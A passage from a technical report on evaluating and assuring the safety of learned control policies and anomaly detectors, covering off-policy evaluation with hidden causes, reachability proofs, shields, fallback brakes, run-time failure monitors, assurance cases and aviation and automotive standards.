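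Hidden causes are worse because more data does not help. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but doctors can see at the bedside that half of them are severely ill. A drug helps both the severely ill patients and the others.

| Patients | Treated | Survived with treatment | Survived without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severely ill | 400 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| 500 less ill | 100 | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
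| All, as recorded | 500 | 295 of 500 (59%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The last row would lead the tester to estimate 80% survival for never treating and 59% for always treating. The true figures are 65% and 72.5%, so the estimates rank the two policies in the wrong order. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) explains the high scores of zero-drug policies in several sepsis studies the same way.

Doctors also sometimes stop treatment because they no longer expect the patient to live. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes doctors withdrawing vasopressors for comfort care, often with no label in the data to distinguish this from stopping them because the patient has recovered. The AI Clinician study tried to remove such patients by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the recorded period, and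 died within 24 hours of that point. This rule would have kept a patient who died two days after the period ended.

No statistical test on the log can prove that hidden causes are absent, but a tester can ask how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the recorded probability of treatment is 0.5. If the true probability could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on what the doctors saw, each patient's weight could lie between 1.25 and 5. The tester gives the low weight to survivors and the high weight to those who died, then does the reverse. These two weightings give a survival range of 50% to 94% for never treating and 26% to 85% for always treating. The ranges overlap, so these records can't show which policy is better. Only clinicians can judge whether 0.2 to 0.8 is a reasonable range.

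*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops estimators for patients whose state is only partly observed. It tests them on a sepsis simulator, where the new policy's true value was known to be −2.275, worse than the −1.799 of the policy that generated the data. Such tests can expose a bad estimator, but they can't confirm that its assumptions hold in a hospital. Hidden causes are less of a problem when the logged policy was software. An earlier controller for the delivery vehicle, for example, used only its recorded sensor readings, and its developers can log the exact probability of each action. But if the controller always took the same action in a given state, the log contains no other actions to compare in that state.

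Rare harms go undetected for the same reason as in random testing, but detecting them depends on the effective sample size rather than the size of the database. If 25 matching patients suffered no harm from a treatment, and they were typical of the rest, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm would be 11%.

### High-confidence lower bounds

Some methods replace the bootstrap with a bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

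$$V \ \ge\ \hat V - w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\hat V$ is the unweighted-average estimator given earlier and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. To keep the subtracted margin at 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the tester needs about $150\,w_{\max}^2$ patients. In the two-action example, that is about 490 patients for one decision, 53,000 for five and 2.4 trillion for 20.

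Capping the weights makes the margin smaller, and the bound stays valid because capping can only lower the average. But it can lower the average a lot. With 20 decisions and a cap of 100, the capped estimate would average only 26% even if everyone survived, and the margin still requires 1.5 million patients. Bounds that use the measured variance are tighter, but they would still need millions of patients because the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 19,800. All of these bounds account only for chance, so even a tight bound can be false if the behaviour policy is wrong or there is a hidden cause.

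A tester can do this calculation before looking at any outcomes, to see whether the log could ever support the intended claim. About 490 patients are enough again if the policy copies the doctors except at one decision, because every other ratio is then 1. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) accordingly expect recorded data to be most reliable for refining existing practice. They warn that even a well-evaluated policy may fail in another hospital, or in the same one a year later if standards of treatment change.

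## Proofs, shields and run-time monitors

Random tests and guided searches leave most of a policy's possible states unvisited. A proof can cover every state in a region if the tester has a mathematical model of the policy and its environment. When a proof isn't feasible, engineers can add a second program that checks the policy while it runs and overrides it or raises an alarm when danger is near.

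### Proving that a policy stays safe

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If the set never contains a forbidden state, the system is safe when it starts from any state the analysis covered.

Suppose the delivery vehicle drives straight at the obstacle, and $d$ is the distance between them in metres. Its neural network moves it forward by $0.5(d - 0.4)$ metres per step, or backward if this number is negative, and wheel slip changes the movement by up to 2 cm. The next distance is then

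$$d' = d - 0.5\,(d - 0.4) + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.02 .$$

The vehicle starts between 1 and 1.2 metres away, and its first movement is between 0.3 and 0.4 metres. A crude analysis treats these ranges as independent, so it puts the smallest possible distance afterwards at 1 − 0.4 − 0.02, or 0.58 metres. This is too low, because the vehicle moves 0.4 metres only if it starts 1.2 metres away, and it moves 0.3 metres if it starts 1 metre away. A more precise analysis accounts for this dependence by first simplifying the formula to $d' = 0.5d + 0.2 + w$.

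| Step | Separate ranges (metres) | Linked ranges (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.06 to 0.92 | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.23 to 1.11 | 0.40 to 0.49 |

By step 4 the crude range includes a collision that can't happen. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, and the tester can try again with smaller starting ranges or a more precise method. The linked formula also gives a proof for missions of any length. If the distance is at least 0.36 metres, the next distance is at least 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.36 metres, so the vehicle never gets closer than that.

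This result holds only for the model and the property in the proof. If the wheels can slip by 20 cm per step, the same calculation no longer rules out a collision. The vehicle in the example also stays about 40 cm from the obstacle forever, so it fails its mission even though it satisfies the proven property.

Probabilistic model checking handles questions about chance. Once the policy is fixed, each state leads to the next with known probabilities, and the probability of a collision follows from a set of equations. Suppose a vehicle far from the obstacle drifts near it with probability 0.2 and otherwise passes safely. From the near position it collides with probability 0.05, returns to the far position with probability 0.15, and otherwise passes. The collision probabilities from the two positions satisfy

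$$p_{\text{far}} = 0.2\,p_{\text{near}}, \qquad p_{\text{near}} = 0.05 + 0.15\,p_{\text{far}},$$

which gives about 5.2% from the near position and 1.0% from the far one. There is no sampling error, but the 0.05 had to come from somewhere. If the true figure is 0.10, both answers double.

### Which policies can be verified

The methods that Mazouni and colleagues reviewed differ in what they require from the tester.

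| Method | What the tester needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate abstraction, which groups states by conditions such as "closer than 1 metre" | The network's weights, a formal model of the task, and the conditions | The tester has to choose the conditions by hand |
| Interval analysis of single decisions | The network's weights and rules for acceptable actions | It does not follow the consequences over several steps |
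| Mixed-integer programming, for networks with memory | The network's weights and a linear model of the task | It covers a limited number of steps and scales badly |
| Statistical model checking | A formal model that a computer can run | It estimates a probability from samples, so it is not a proof |

One interval tool in the review, ProVe, reports the share of the input region in which the network breaks a rule. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it is not a failure rate, because a policy that breaks a rule in 1% of the region may still spend half its time there.

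The main obstacle to proving properties of a network is its size. The networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test for verification tools after researchers at Stanford proved properties of them in 2017. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. In the comparison of fuzzers by Kang and colleagues, even the policy for MountainCar has 134,000 weights, and the CARLA driving policy has 1.5 million.

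The number of inputs also matters. MountainCar has only two, so a tester could divide the input space into small squares and analyse each one. The delivery vehicle has 48 sensor readings, and just halving the range of each would produce about 280 trillion pieces. Bensalem and colleagues report that methods for proving a network's robustness to small changes are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may vary. Their procedure sensibly starts formal verification only after less demanding methods have stopped finding errors, since one counterexample makes the proof impossible.

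### Constructing a shield

A shield checks each action against a simple model of the surroundings, without analysing the network, and replaces the action if it could lead to a forbidden state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the construction using a 100-litre hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

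1. Write an abstract model that keeps only what matters for safety. Here the open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and users draw off 0 to 1. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn about.
2. Mark the forbidden states, in which the tank is too full or too empty or the valve has switched too soon.
3. Compute the states from which safety can still be kept, whatever the surroundings do.
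4. While the agent runs, allow only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

The third step treats safety as a game against the surroundings. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not forbidden and repeatedly removes states from which the agent could be forced out:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k \,\}.$$

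When no more states can be removed, the shield uses the remaining set $W$. For the tank, the highest safe level is 99 litres. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the limit is 97, because 2 litres may flow in while none flows out. With two seconds left the limit is 95, and with three it is 93. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

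A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and correct it if necessary. The second kind also works with a policy that was trained without a shield. But an agent trained with such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always corrects them. The shield must then stay on in service, and the tester has to test the agent and shield together.

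The delivery vehicle has infinitely many states. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) divides the state space into a grid, solves the game on the grid's cells, and proves that the guarantee carries over to the original system. Such a proof requires the program to find every cell that an action could lead to. If the program searches by trying sample points, it may miss one.

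### What shields cost

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two small grid worlds, a simulated car and the submarine game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all the experiments, and usually learned faster. In the larger grid world, however, the shielded agent found the best route only when it gave the shield three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

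These were small tasks with accurate models, so they are weak evidence of how much a shield reduces performance when its model has to be cautious. Even a small reduction could matter for the delivery vehicle, which reached its goal in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 missions, against a requirement of 60%. If a shield blocked a narrow passage and three of the successful missions ran out of energy as a result, the vehicle would miss the requirement.

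*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user choose how cautious the shield should be. The user states a safety property and the probability with which the shield must enforce it, or replaces chance events in the model with an opponent to get a worst-case guarantee. A lower probability leaves the agent more freedom. A tester should check whether the probability applies to a whole mission or to each action, because small risks per action add up.

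The guarantee also holds only while the surroundings match the model. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent. If 3 litres flow into the tank in a second, which the model rules out, the game moves to a state from which the agent can no longer lose, and the shield then allows every action. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it removes the protection when it is most needed. Engineers should have the system detect such a mismatch and switch to something safer.

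### Fallback controllers

The safer alternative is often a simple controller that only has to prevent harm, such as one that applies the brakes. Suppose the delivery vehicle's top speed is 1 metre per second, it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and a checker measures the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds. The vehicle needs $1^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres to stop and may travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. If the checker hands control to the brakes whenever the obstacle is within 0.35 metres, the vehicle can't hit it, whatever the neural network does.

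This argument depends on the distance sensor, the checker, the brakes and the assumption that the obstacle stands still, not on the network's weights, training or reward. Engineers have tested sensors, checkers and brakes for decades, and developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. The policy still has to reach its goal often enough, but testers can measure that with a few thousand missions.

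Engineers who test the fallback instead of proving it safe need to test it in the situations where the policy hands over control. If the policy gets into trouble in 8% of missions and the fallback fails in 1% of random missions, the combined failure rate is not necessarily 0.08%, because a wet floor could both get the policy into trouble and keep the fallback from stopping the machine.

A fallback for one hazard may make another worse. Stopping prevents collisions, but if the delivery vehicle stops inside an unsafe zone, the goods are damaged after about 20 steps. The vehicle loses energy even while standing still.

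Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. In sepsis treatment, withholding drugs or giving too much can kill the patient, so no simple dose is safe for everyone. In other cases, a safe action exists only for a while. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. In such systems a fallback can reduce the risk, but much of the safety case still depends on showing that the policy itself is safe.

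### Predicting a failure during an episode

A run-time monitor predicts from the episode so far whether the episode will end in failure. It needs no model of the environment, so it can be used where a shield can't, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, argues for using a monitor because no testing method can find every possible violation.

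In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor on the same idea as STARLA's fault predictor. They ran a trained agent from random starting states, recorded which episodes ended in a violation, and grouped states by the agent's Q-values. Two states belong to the same group if, for each action, their Q-values round up to the same multiple of a chosen step size, so a larger step gives coarser groups. With a step of 0.2, values of 0.45 and 0.55 both round up to 0.6, while 0.65 rounds up to 0.8. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. They then trained a random forest to predict a violation from the groups an episode had visited.

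The monitor updates its prediction at every step. Its trees disagree to some extent, so Zolfagharian and colleagues compute an interval around the trees' average prediction, and the monitor raises the alarm when the upper end exceeds 50%. This gives earlier warnings than waiting for the average to reach 50%, but also more false alarms. The interval measures only how much the trees disagree, so it can be narrow even when they are all wrong.

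The table shows the results for 1,000 new episodes of each task. A violation means that the cart leaves its track in Cart-Pole or that the car crosses the left border in Mountain-Car.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Violations predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average steps between alarm and violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |

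The monitor worked very well on the two simple tasks but much less well on the highway task, the only one with other traffic. There it missed about a third of the 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. Even if it had caught every collision, only 56% of its warnings would have been right. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that nearly 45% of the highway episode remained on average when the alarm came, but that was three driving decisions, and sometimes only one. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the fallback can act.

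The monitor relies on Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates. If they do not reflect a hazard, they may stay normal until the crash, and the experiments would not expose this weakness. The monitor also ignores any group of states that did not occur in its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues found such states rare and harmless in their tests, and considered stopping the agent as the alternative. Stopping would usually be the better choice for a new hazard in service.

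### Accuracy and the base rate

Kang and colleagues used the crashes from their fuzzers to train monitors for BipedalWalker. Each monitor was a neural network that received 25 consecutive steps of an episode, either the last 25 before a crash or 25 from a random point in a successful episode. They trained one monitor on the crashes from each of the six testing methods and tested every monitor on the crashes from all six. Across the 36 results, accuracy was typically above 95% and never below 93%. The false alarm rate was mostly below 1% and at most 5.2%.

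The high accuracy across methods suggests that the walker's falls look alike whichever method provoked them. It also obscures some poor results, because crashes made up only 30% of the data and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 70% accurate. The monitor trained on crashes found by random testing was 93.2% accurate on those found by CureFuzz. Its false alarm rate was 0.24%, so nearly all its errors must have been missed crashes, which works out to about 22% of all the crashes.

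In service, crashes are much rarer than in this data. The walker failed in 1.6% of random episodes. Suppose a monitor warns in 95% of the episodes that crash and stays silent in 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 episodes, 160 crash and the monitor warns in 152 of them. It also warns in 492 of the 9,840 safe episodes. The share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{152}{152 + 492} \approx 24\% .$$

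| Episodes that crash | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 30%, as in the training data | 89% |
| 1.6%, as in random tests of the walker | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the monitor's warnings are false. Three false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable if a warning only makes a vehicle slow down for a few seconds. But if a warning triggers an emergency stop on a motorway, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the correct ones prevent.

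A monitor that checks continuously also has many chances to raise a false alarm. An episode of 300 steps contains 276 overlapping stretches of 25 steps. If the stretches were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all safe episodes. The true share would be lower because overlapping stretches are far from independent. Testers should therefore measure false alarms per episode or per hour, not per stretch. They should also measure how early the warnings come, because a monitor that uses the last 25 steps before a fall may be detecting a robot that is already falling.

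### Who checks the monitor?

Many monitors are anomaly detectors, such as the autoencoder that rejects unfamiliar camera images in SMIRK. Without labels, nobody knows how many dangerous states such a detector misses, so it has the same lack of ground truth as the policy it monitors.

Evidence breaks this circle only if it does not depend on either component's judgement. The most useful such evidence is the outcome of an episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues recorded their monitor's alarms without acting on them, let every episode run to its end, and used whether it crashed as the label. They could do this because the crashes were simulated. Alarms are much harder to judge once a monitor can stop a real vehicle, because when it does and no crash follows, either the alarm was false or the stop prevented a crash.

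A tester can use a simulator that saves its state to check both a monitor's alarms and its fallback. At each alarm, the tester saves the state and runs the simulation from there twice, once with the policy still in control and once with the fallback. The first run shows whether the alarm was right, and the second shows whether the fallback would have helped. Episodes without an alarm also have to run to the end, because they contain any failures the monitor missed.

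The strength of the evidence depends on the number of crashes, not the number of episodes. Catching all 99 violations in Cart-Pole supports a miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. If the policy fails in one episode out of 10,000, collecting 99 failures would take about a million randomly sampled episodes. A fuzzer can find crashes faster, but the miss rate then applies to the fuzzer's crashes. The 22% in the Kang results shows how much the rate can change between sources of crashes.

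Testers can use a model of the system to label states as safe or dangerous without needing a crash. In the water tank, if the level is above 95 litres and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, the controller can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow. A monitor that raises no alarm at that point has missed a danger, even if the tank doesn't overflow. If such a model is available, though, a shield built from it will usually be better than a monitor.

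Testers can create hazards that no model contains and keep them out of the monitor's training data. The delivery vehicle's testers could wet the floor, jam a wheel or cover a sensor, at low speed and with a soft obstacle, and see whether the monitor reacts in time. As with the artificial knocks in the gearbox, failing such a test is stronger evidence against the monitor than passing is evidence for it.

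## Arguing that the component is safe: assurance cases and standards

Failure rates, proofs and monitoring records each cover one property of a component, so none alone shows that it is safe to use. Engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and independent assessors can check the reasoning as well as the results. Checking the reasoning is especially useful without ground truth, because much of the evidence then depends on assumptions about a simulator or an unlabelled data set.

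### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, for example that a vehicle can deliver goods at a certain site without unacceptable risk. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, and they write down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. They also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim even if the evidence for it were accurate. For example, an accurate count of 30,000 simulated missions without a collision does not support the claim about the real site if the simulated floor is always dry and the real one is often wet.

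The broad claim usually depends on all the narrower ones, so if one is defeated, strong evidence for another cannot make up for it. For example, a proof that a vehicle never hits an obstacle does not establish the broad claim if the vehicle ruins its cargo in a radiation zone.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building an assurance case for a supervised component. Each of its six stages supplies a template argument that the engineers complete with their own evidence. If a later stage reveals a problem, they return to an earlier one. SMIRK's engineers used AMLAS for their pedestrian detector.

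### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues kept the six stages when they adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, but changed the contents of most of them.

**Stage 1, safety scoping**, stays the same. The engineers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. For the delivery vehicle, they used a HAZOP, a structured review of how an operation could deviate from its intended course, to set the limit of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. AMLAS assumes these requirements are correct, and they are justified in the safety case for the whole system.

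**Stage 2, safety requirements**, translates them into terms a machine learning engineer can use. For a pedestrian detector, a limit on collisions becomes limits on misses and false alarms. The delivery vehicle's requirements need no translation because its policy controls all its movements, but the requirements for a policy that only steered a car would need some. The engineers also identify requirements that conflict with the task, because the developers need to know about these conflicts before they design the reward. For example, avoiding the obstacle and the unsafe zones can make the goal harder to reach.

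**Stage 3, data management**, changes the most. It produces three plans instead of data sets. The training plan covers the simulator, how episodes start and end, and the measurements that show whether the agent is learning. The developers' internal test plan describes how they will evaluate the trained policy. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers may not see while they build the system. AMLAS requires data to have four properties, and Imrie and colleagues apply these to the simulator and the training plan.

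| Property | Example for a supervised component | Equivalent for a policy trained in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The training images come from the camera model used in service | The simulated sensor inputs match those of the real system |
| Accuracy | Experts have checked the labels | The simulator reproduces the real dynamics |
| Balance | Each month supplies a similar number of weather records | Training encourages exploration and returns to states where necessary |
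| Completeness | A security camera's data include day and night | The simulator covers the whole operating environment |

Accuracy is harder to check for a simulator than for labels. An expert can correct labels one at a time, but an error in the simulated friction affects every episode and can be found only by comparing the simulator with a real vehicle. Balance is also hard to plan, because placing the objects uniformly at random balances the delivery vehicle's starting positions but not the situations its actions lead to.

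**Stage 4, model learning**, needs little change. The developers write the reward function, train one or more policies and choose the one that performs best in the internal tests. They record the reward function in the development log so a later team can see what the agent was trained to do.

In **Stage 5, model verification**, the independent team carries out its plan. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to focus on potentially unsafe scenarios. They also recommend attempting a formal model, even if it turns out to be unusable, because building one makes engineers examine the problem more closely.

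In **Stage 6, deployment**, engineers test the component inside the complete system. AMLAS requires them to log erroneous outputs. For a policy, the log must contain sequences of states, because the decision that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier.

### What the demonstration leaves untested

The delivery vehicle reached stage 5. It met its requirements in random missions but not in missions that began near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3. The verification team had also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further missions, from which a model checker calculated a success rate of 60.4%, a collision rate of 5.8% and an average of 17.5 time steps in unsafe zones.

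Imrie and colleagues treat these figures as consistent evidence that the vehicle complies, but the evidence is weaker than that. The model checker's probabilities came from a sample, and if the 5,000 missions were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 59% to 62%, which extends below the required 60%. Chance could also explain the shortfall near the obstacle, since with only 250 missions the interval for the success rate there is about 51% to 64%. The longer average time in unsafe zones looks more serious. A verification plan should therefore state how many missions to run and how far above the limit a result must be.

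Imrie and colleagues demonstrate only one pass through the first five stages. They did not revise the plans and train a better vehicle, and they did not try stage 6 or a physical robot, although they plan to use one. They describe the evidence but do not write out the finished argument.

Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is true only because the vehicle has no real counterpart. The example therefore satisfies accuracy and relevance by definition. It does not show how to establish these properties for a real machine, which is the hardest part of stage 3. Separate teams would not solve this problem if both used the same faulty simulator.

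Imrie and colleagues also mention a safety case for a learned component on the QCar, a small physical vehicle. That work applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and only after the component was finished. Neither example traces a policy from its first requirements to safe operation on real hardware.

### A draft argument for the delivery vehicle

Suppose the engineers add the emergency brake described earlier, which stops the vehicle when it gets too close to the obstacle. Their main claim is that the vehicle with this brake is safe enough to deliver goods at one particular site.

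| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle does not hit the obstacle | Stopping-distance calculation and tests of the sensor, checker and brakes | The obstacle stands still and the floor gives normal grip | The floor is wet |
| It spends at most 20 steps in unsafe zones in at least 95% of missions | Random missions and missions that start near the obstacle, all with the brake active | The simulated zones match the real ones | The brake stops the vehicle inside a zone |
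| It reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | The same missions | The simulated wheels and sensors match the real ones | The brake blocks narrow routes |
| These requirements cover the important hazards | The hazard review | The reviewers thought of every serious hazard | An operator has to enter an unsafe zone to retrieve the vehicle |

The 95% in the second row is an example, since the original requirement doesn't include a probability. The current policy would probably fail this claim near the obstacle, where it averages more than 20 steps. The third claim is also in doubt, because the measured success rate has almost no margin.

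The last row shows a hazard that none of the three requirements covers. The vehicle apparently ran out of energy in about a third of the developers' test missions. If it stops in a radiation zone, the person who fetches it may be in more danger than anyone was during the mission. More tests against the existing requirements would not reveal this hazard, because the vehicle could meet all three and still stop there.

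### A draft argument for the gearbox detector

The safest argument for the gearbox relies on regular inspections, not on the detector. Suppose a visible crack takes at least 600 operating hours to break a tooth, and technicians open the gearbox every 200 hours. Each crack is then present for at least three inspections. If an inspection misses 10% of cracks, and the misses are independent, only one crack in 1,000 is missed all three times.

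| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections find cracks before a tooth breaks | Crack-growth tests and inspection records | Cracks grow slowly and inspectors' misses are independent | A crack grows where no inspector can see it |
| The detector seldom stops the crane unnecessarily | Calibration on recordings from a gearbox that inspectors found sound | New normal recordings resemble the old ones | Cold weather or normal wear raises the scores |
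| The detector finds some cracks early | Tests with a notched tooth | A notch sounds like a natural crack | Natural cracks are quieter |

If the last claim fails, the inspections still protect people. The argument changes if the factory decides that the detector makes frequent inspections unnecessary. With an inspection every 600 hours, a crack may be present for only one inspection, which has a 10% chance of missing it. To reduce the chance of missing a crack to one in 1,000 again, the detector would have to catch 99% of the cracks that inspectors miss.

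If the operator relaxes existing precautions once the detector is installed, the safety claim depends on the detector's miss rate, even though the detector itself is unchanged. A low miss rate is much harder to show. With the alarm figures from the earlier example, technicians would have to open about 29,000 randomly chosen unflagged gearboxes without finding a crack to support even a general detection rate of 99%. The cracks that inspectors miss may also be the hardest to detect automatically. Assessors should therefore ask which precautions the operator plans to relax.

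### European aviation

Aviation authorities control this dependence through assurance levels, which set how much evidence a component needs according to how bad its failure could be. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where the effects are minor, to E, where a failure does not affect safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Concept Paper Issue 02* (March 2024) concentrates on supervised learning but includes "an initial set of objectives" for unsupervised learning. EASA will at first accept supervised components only below levels A and B. It restricts unsupervised components to level D and the corresponding lowest levels for air traffic software. Developers also can't justify a lower level for part of a machine learning component by its place in a larger system.

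EASA sets the stricter limit because methods for meeting some objectives are less mature for unsupervised learning. Its example is the generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a component may perform on new data than in testing. An anomaly detector has no measured miss rate to extend to new data unless somebody has labelled real faults.

EASA's text allows unsupervised components, but only where a failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* instead describes EASA as accepting only components developed by supervised learning on fixed data. Under EASA's text, an unsupervised detector that only suggested an extra inspection of a helicopter's main gearbox might qualify, but one that replaced inspections could not, because a missed crack might bring the aircraft down. In Issue 02, EASA postpones reinforcement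 learning to a later edition.

That edition, *Proposed Issue 03*, came out on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August and still called it a proposed issue in a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Developers of reinforcement learning policies therefore have a draft to work from, but its objectives may change.

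*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the draft's opening chapters, describes how EASA intends to replace the usual practice of tracing each line of code to a requirement. Developers would precisely define the conditions in which the component must work, then show that its training data or scenarios cover them. This is sensible but incomplete for a reinforcement learning policy, because a mission can start within the defined conditions and still reach a situation that the training barely covered.

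Neither edition is law, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which for aircraft mainly obliges the authorities to take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can use the concept paper's objectives in individual projects through special conditions agreed with the applicant, so guidance that is generally optional can become a practical condition of approval for one aircraft.

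### The joint standard and the FAA

Companies usually show compliance by following a technical standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic recognise. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing one for machine learning, called ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

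According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release will cover only levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Guidance for reinforcement learning will take longer. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for such systems, with a target date of 30 June 2027, and an agreed method for filling those gaps will presumably come later.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers individual applications first and expects general standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case involving a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance for this network at design assurance level D, with the pilot making every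 decision.

This case is a poor precedent for a policy or an anomaly detector because the network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation, so testers could presumably compare its outputs with the algorithm's. The FAA's general expectations also depend on known outputs. They include a model's precision, meaning its agreement with expected outputs, and its expected error in use. Without known outputs, an applicant would have to replace these measures with whole-mission failure rates or inspection results and persuade the FAA to accept the replacements.

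The FAA also objects that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished component. Both are necessary for a learned policy. A careful process can still produce a bad policy, as the variation between training runs shows, and tests of the finished policy rely on a simulator and requirements that came from the process.

### Road vehicles and industrial machinery

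In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It includes guidance on the evidence for an assurance argument and supplements existing standards on faulty electronics and on systems that work as designed but not well enough. Its scope depends on the kind of vehicle, not the kind of learning, so it covers a policy that drives a production car but not the crane or a delivery vehicle confined to a private site.

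ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, deals with functional safety in general, which concerns the parts of a system that must act correctly to prevent harm. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The delivery vehicle's policy would belong in the first group if there were no emergency brake. The brake puts the vehicle in the second group, though the policy still affects safety through how often it triggers the brake. The report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025.

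The table separates law from the other documents.

| Document | Status | Force | Relevance to these components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Law | In aviation, works mainly through later rules |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published | Guidance | Unsupervised learning at the lowest levels only |
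| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | None yet | Adds reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | None yet | Separate report planned on reinforcement learning |
| FAA agreement with Collins | Approved | Applies to one project | A neural network that advises pilots |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | AI in production road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Information only | AI in or alongside safety functions |
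| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in 2025 | None as a draft | Planned requirements for the same subject |

### Certify now, or rely on a conventional safeguard?

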